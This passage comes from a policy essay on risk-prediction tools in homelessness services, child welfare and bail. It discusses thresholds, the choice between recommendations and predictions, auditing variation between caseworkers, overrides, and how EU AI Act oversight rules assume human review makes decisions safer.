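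The team used the framework to judge the results of the Utah trial under many different assumptions about how much harm different outcomes do. They did not build a triage score for judges to use, despite the paper's name. The more harm they attributed to cash bail itself, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges decided better with the printout. When they also took into account what happens after cash bail, it became less clear whether judges did better with or without the printout. A court therefore can't tell from the trial whether the printout helped if it hasn't decided how bad needless bail is.

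The theoretical argument for predicting what an intervention would change is strong, but there is no experimental evidence here that officials make better decisions when they see such predictions. An official might also find two risks harder to use than one, especially during a short phone call.

### Who sets the threshold?

When an agency can investigate as many reports as it likes, someone has to decide how much risk justifies an investigation. This is a value judgement, so the case for letting managers or legislators make it rests on their authority and accountability, which no experiment can establish. If the agency doesn't show a threshold on the screen, whoever is on duty has to choose one.

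When places are scarce, the number available sets the threshold, and the agency has to decide which cases compete for each place. Suppose two caseworkers have one place each. The first has households whose risk would fall by 0.30 and 0.25 if housed, and the second has households whose risk would fall by 0.15 and 0.05. If each caseworker houses the household on their own list that would benefit most, risk falls by 0.45 in total. If they share one list, it falls by 0.55. With separate lists, the household that would gain 0.25 misses out because of whose list it is on, even though both caseworkers have accurate predictions and the same goal.

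### Prediction or recommendation?

Once an agency has a goal and a threshold, it can turn them into a recommendation. There is fairly good evidence, notably from Kentucky's bail courts, that recommendations change decisions. If an agency wants its staff to follow a settled policy, a recommendation seems more effective than a prediction alone.

The argument for showing only a prediction is strongest when officials know a lot that the model doesn't. In Colorado, the score seems to have helped because screening teams chose carefully among children with similar scores. A recommendation to investigate every high scorer might have discouraged them from doing so.

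It seems sensible to give recommendations where officials work mostly from the same records as the model, and only predictions where they also hear from the people involved. This is an inference from studies in different settings. An agency could test it by showing the same officials a recommendation in a random half of cases and only a prediction in the rest.

### Measure the spread as well as the average

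Suppose three caseworkers each face the choice between A, B and C many times. Without predictions they can't tell the households apart, so they choose at random, and the expected number of returns averages 1.50. When the screen shows both risks, the first caseworker always houses A, the second B and the third C. The average is still (1.60 + 1.40 + 1.50) / 3 = 1.50.

An evaluation that counted only returns would show no effect from the display. Before the display, household A had a one-in-three chance of being chosen with any caseworker. Afterwards, its chance is either 100% or zero, depending on the caseworker. To notice this, the agency has to compare which households each caseworker chooses, because they all fill the same number of places.

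Before launch, the agency could give all its caseworkers the same set of old files, with names removed, and show the predictions to a random half. It would then record how often each caseworker chose the household that the agency's goal favours, and compare the two groups. A good display should raise the average and narrow the differences between caseworkers. If it raises the average but widens the differences, some caseworkers are probably using the predictions to pursue another goal.

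After launch, each real case goes to only one caseworker, so the agency needs to assign cases by rotation or at random. Otherwise a caseworker who gets harder cases will seem to have different priorities. Some differences will also arise by chance, and the agency can subtract these:

real variance between caseworkers ≈ observed variance − p(1 − p) / n,

where p is the average rate of some choice, such as housing the neediest household, and n is the number of cases each person handles. Suppose the rate is 40% and each caseworker handles 50 cases. Chance alone would give their rates a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the observed figure rises from 10 points before launch to 14 afterwards, the real spread has grown from about 7 points to about 12, although the average may not have moved at all.

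If the spread grows, the agency could ask a random sample of caseworkers to estimate the risks before they choose. If their estimates differ, the caseworkers may need training or a clearer display. If their estimates agree but their choices don't, the agency probably hasn't made its goal clear, or the caseworkers reject it.

The spread needs to be measured because experiments and field data show that it can move in either direction. It grew in the homelessness experiment, while in Allegheny County racial gaps varied less from one screener to another. The audit described here is a proposal based on those results. It would reveal disagreement, but the agency would still have to address it.

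### What if the caseworker knows better?

Steering officials towards one goal may remove discretion that helps people. Kube and colleagues suggest letting workers override some assignments, as a screening tool for homelessness prevention in New York City did, and studying the workers' reasons. Those reasons could reveal facts that a later version of the model should include.

It helps to separate overrides based on facts from overrides based on values. Suppose the agency wants the largest effect, so the display points to B, but the caseworker learns that B's sister can take the family in next month. B's risk without the place might then fall from 0.60 to 0.35. The place would reduce that risk by only 0.05, and C would have the most to gain. Housing C would then serve the agency's goal better than following the display. A caseworker who houses A because they believe the worst-off deserve help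 first replaces the agency's goal with another.

A caseworker who prefers one option can usually find a fact to justify choosing it. The agency could show a second caseworker the file and the new fact without revealing the first caseworker's decision. If second opinions usually support the overrides, the facts probably explain them better than the caseworkers' preferences do. These reviews would take time, so checking a sample of overrides would be more practical than checking every one.

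### What if the goal is wrong?

An institution's goals may be unjust, and a decision aid that serves an unjust goal well does more harm than one that serves it badly. Publishing the goal lets the people affected challenge it, which they can hardly do when each official follows a private rule. But a challenge may take years, and officials who quietly depart from a bad rule can protect people in the meantime. Designers therefore have good reason to keep overrides possible, and to steer officials strongly only towards goals that the public has had a real chance to contest.

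When goals conflict, as the federal ones did, an agency can choose a compromise and state it. Suppose it gives a weight of w to a household's risk from shelter and 1 − w to the fall in risk. At w = 0.4, A scores 0.38, B 0.42 and C 0.24, so B gets the place. At w = 0.6, A scores 0.52 and B 0.48, so A gets it. The choice switches from B to A at w = 0.5, and C never gets the place. The agency still has to choose the weight, but its managers can debate a single number that applies to every household.

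An agency can prepare for policy changes, such as HUD's withdrawal of its priorities, by training a model to predict each household's risk in each service instead of a single "priority score". It can then apply a new rule to the same predictions, whereas it may have to rebuild a model that produces only a priority score. The Public Safety Assessment already keeps its scores separate from each locality's recommendations.

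### What if the score has the wrong target?

A model can predict its target accurately and still mislead, because the target may be a poor measure of what the institution cares about. In the St. Louis data, a household "returned" if it asked for homeless services again within two years. Of the 3,987 households that did, 48% had called the hotline but not been placed in another service by the end of that period. Including these calls was sensible, because counting only placements would have made unmet need look like success. But a family that moved to another city or gave up asking for help would still count as a success.

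HUD's measure has a different weakness, since it covers only people who leave for permanent housing. A model that predicts requests for help in St. Louis could therefore be poor at predicting the rate HUD uses to score an area, and neither requests nor that rate fully measures whether people have somewhere to live.

A better display can't solve this problem and may make it worse, because officials who follow the score more closely also follow more of its mistakes. The agency has to compare the target with other evidence, as Allegheny County did when it matched its scores to hospital records. It should also label the number with exactly what it predicts, such as "chance of asking for homeless services within two years", so that a caseworker who knows a family is about to leave the city can see why the family's score might look too good.

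### What human-oversight rules assume

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as public benefits.

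The article mainly addresses the danger that a system is wrong and people trust it too much. It assumes that a well-informed person who is free to disagree will make decisions safer. This assumption is reasonable when the person can recognise the system's errors, as Allegheny's screeners often did when a fault made scores too low. But in the example of the three households, the predictions are exact, and the three caseworkers understand them and are free to override them. The caseworkers could meet all these requirements and still each give the place to a different household.
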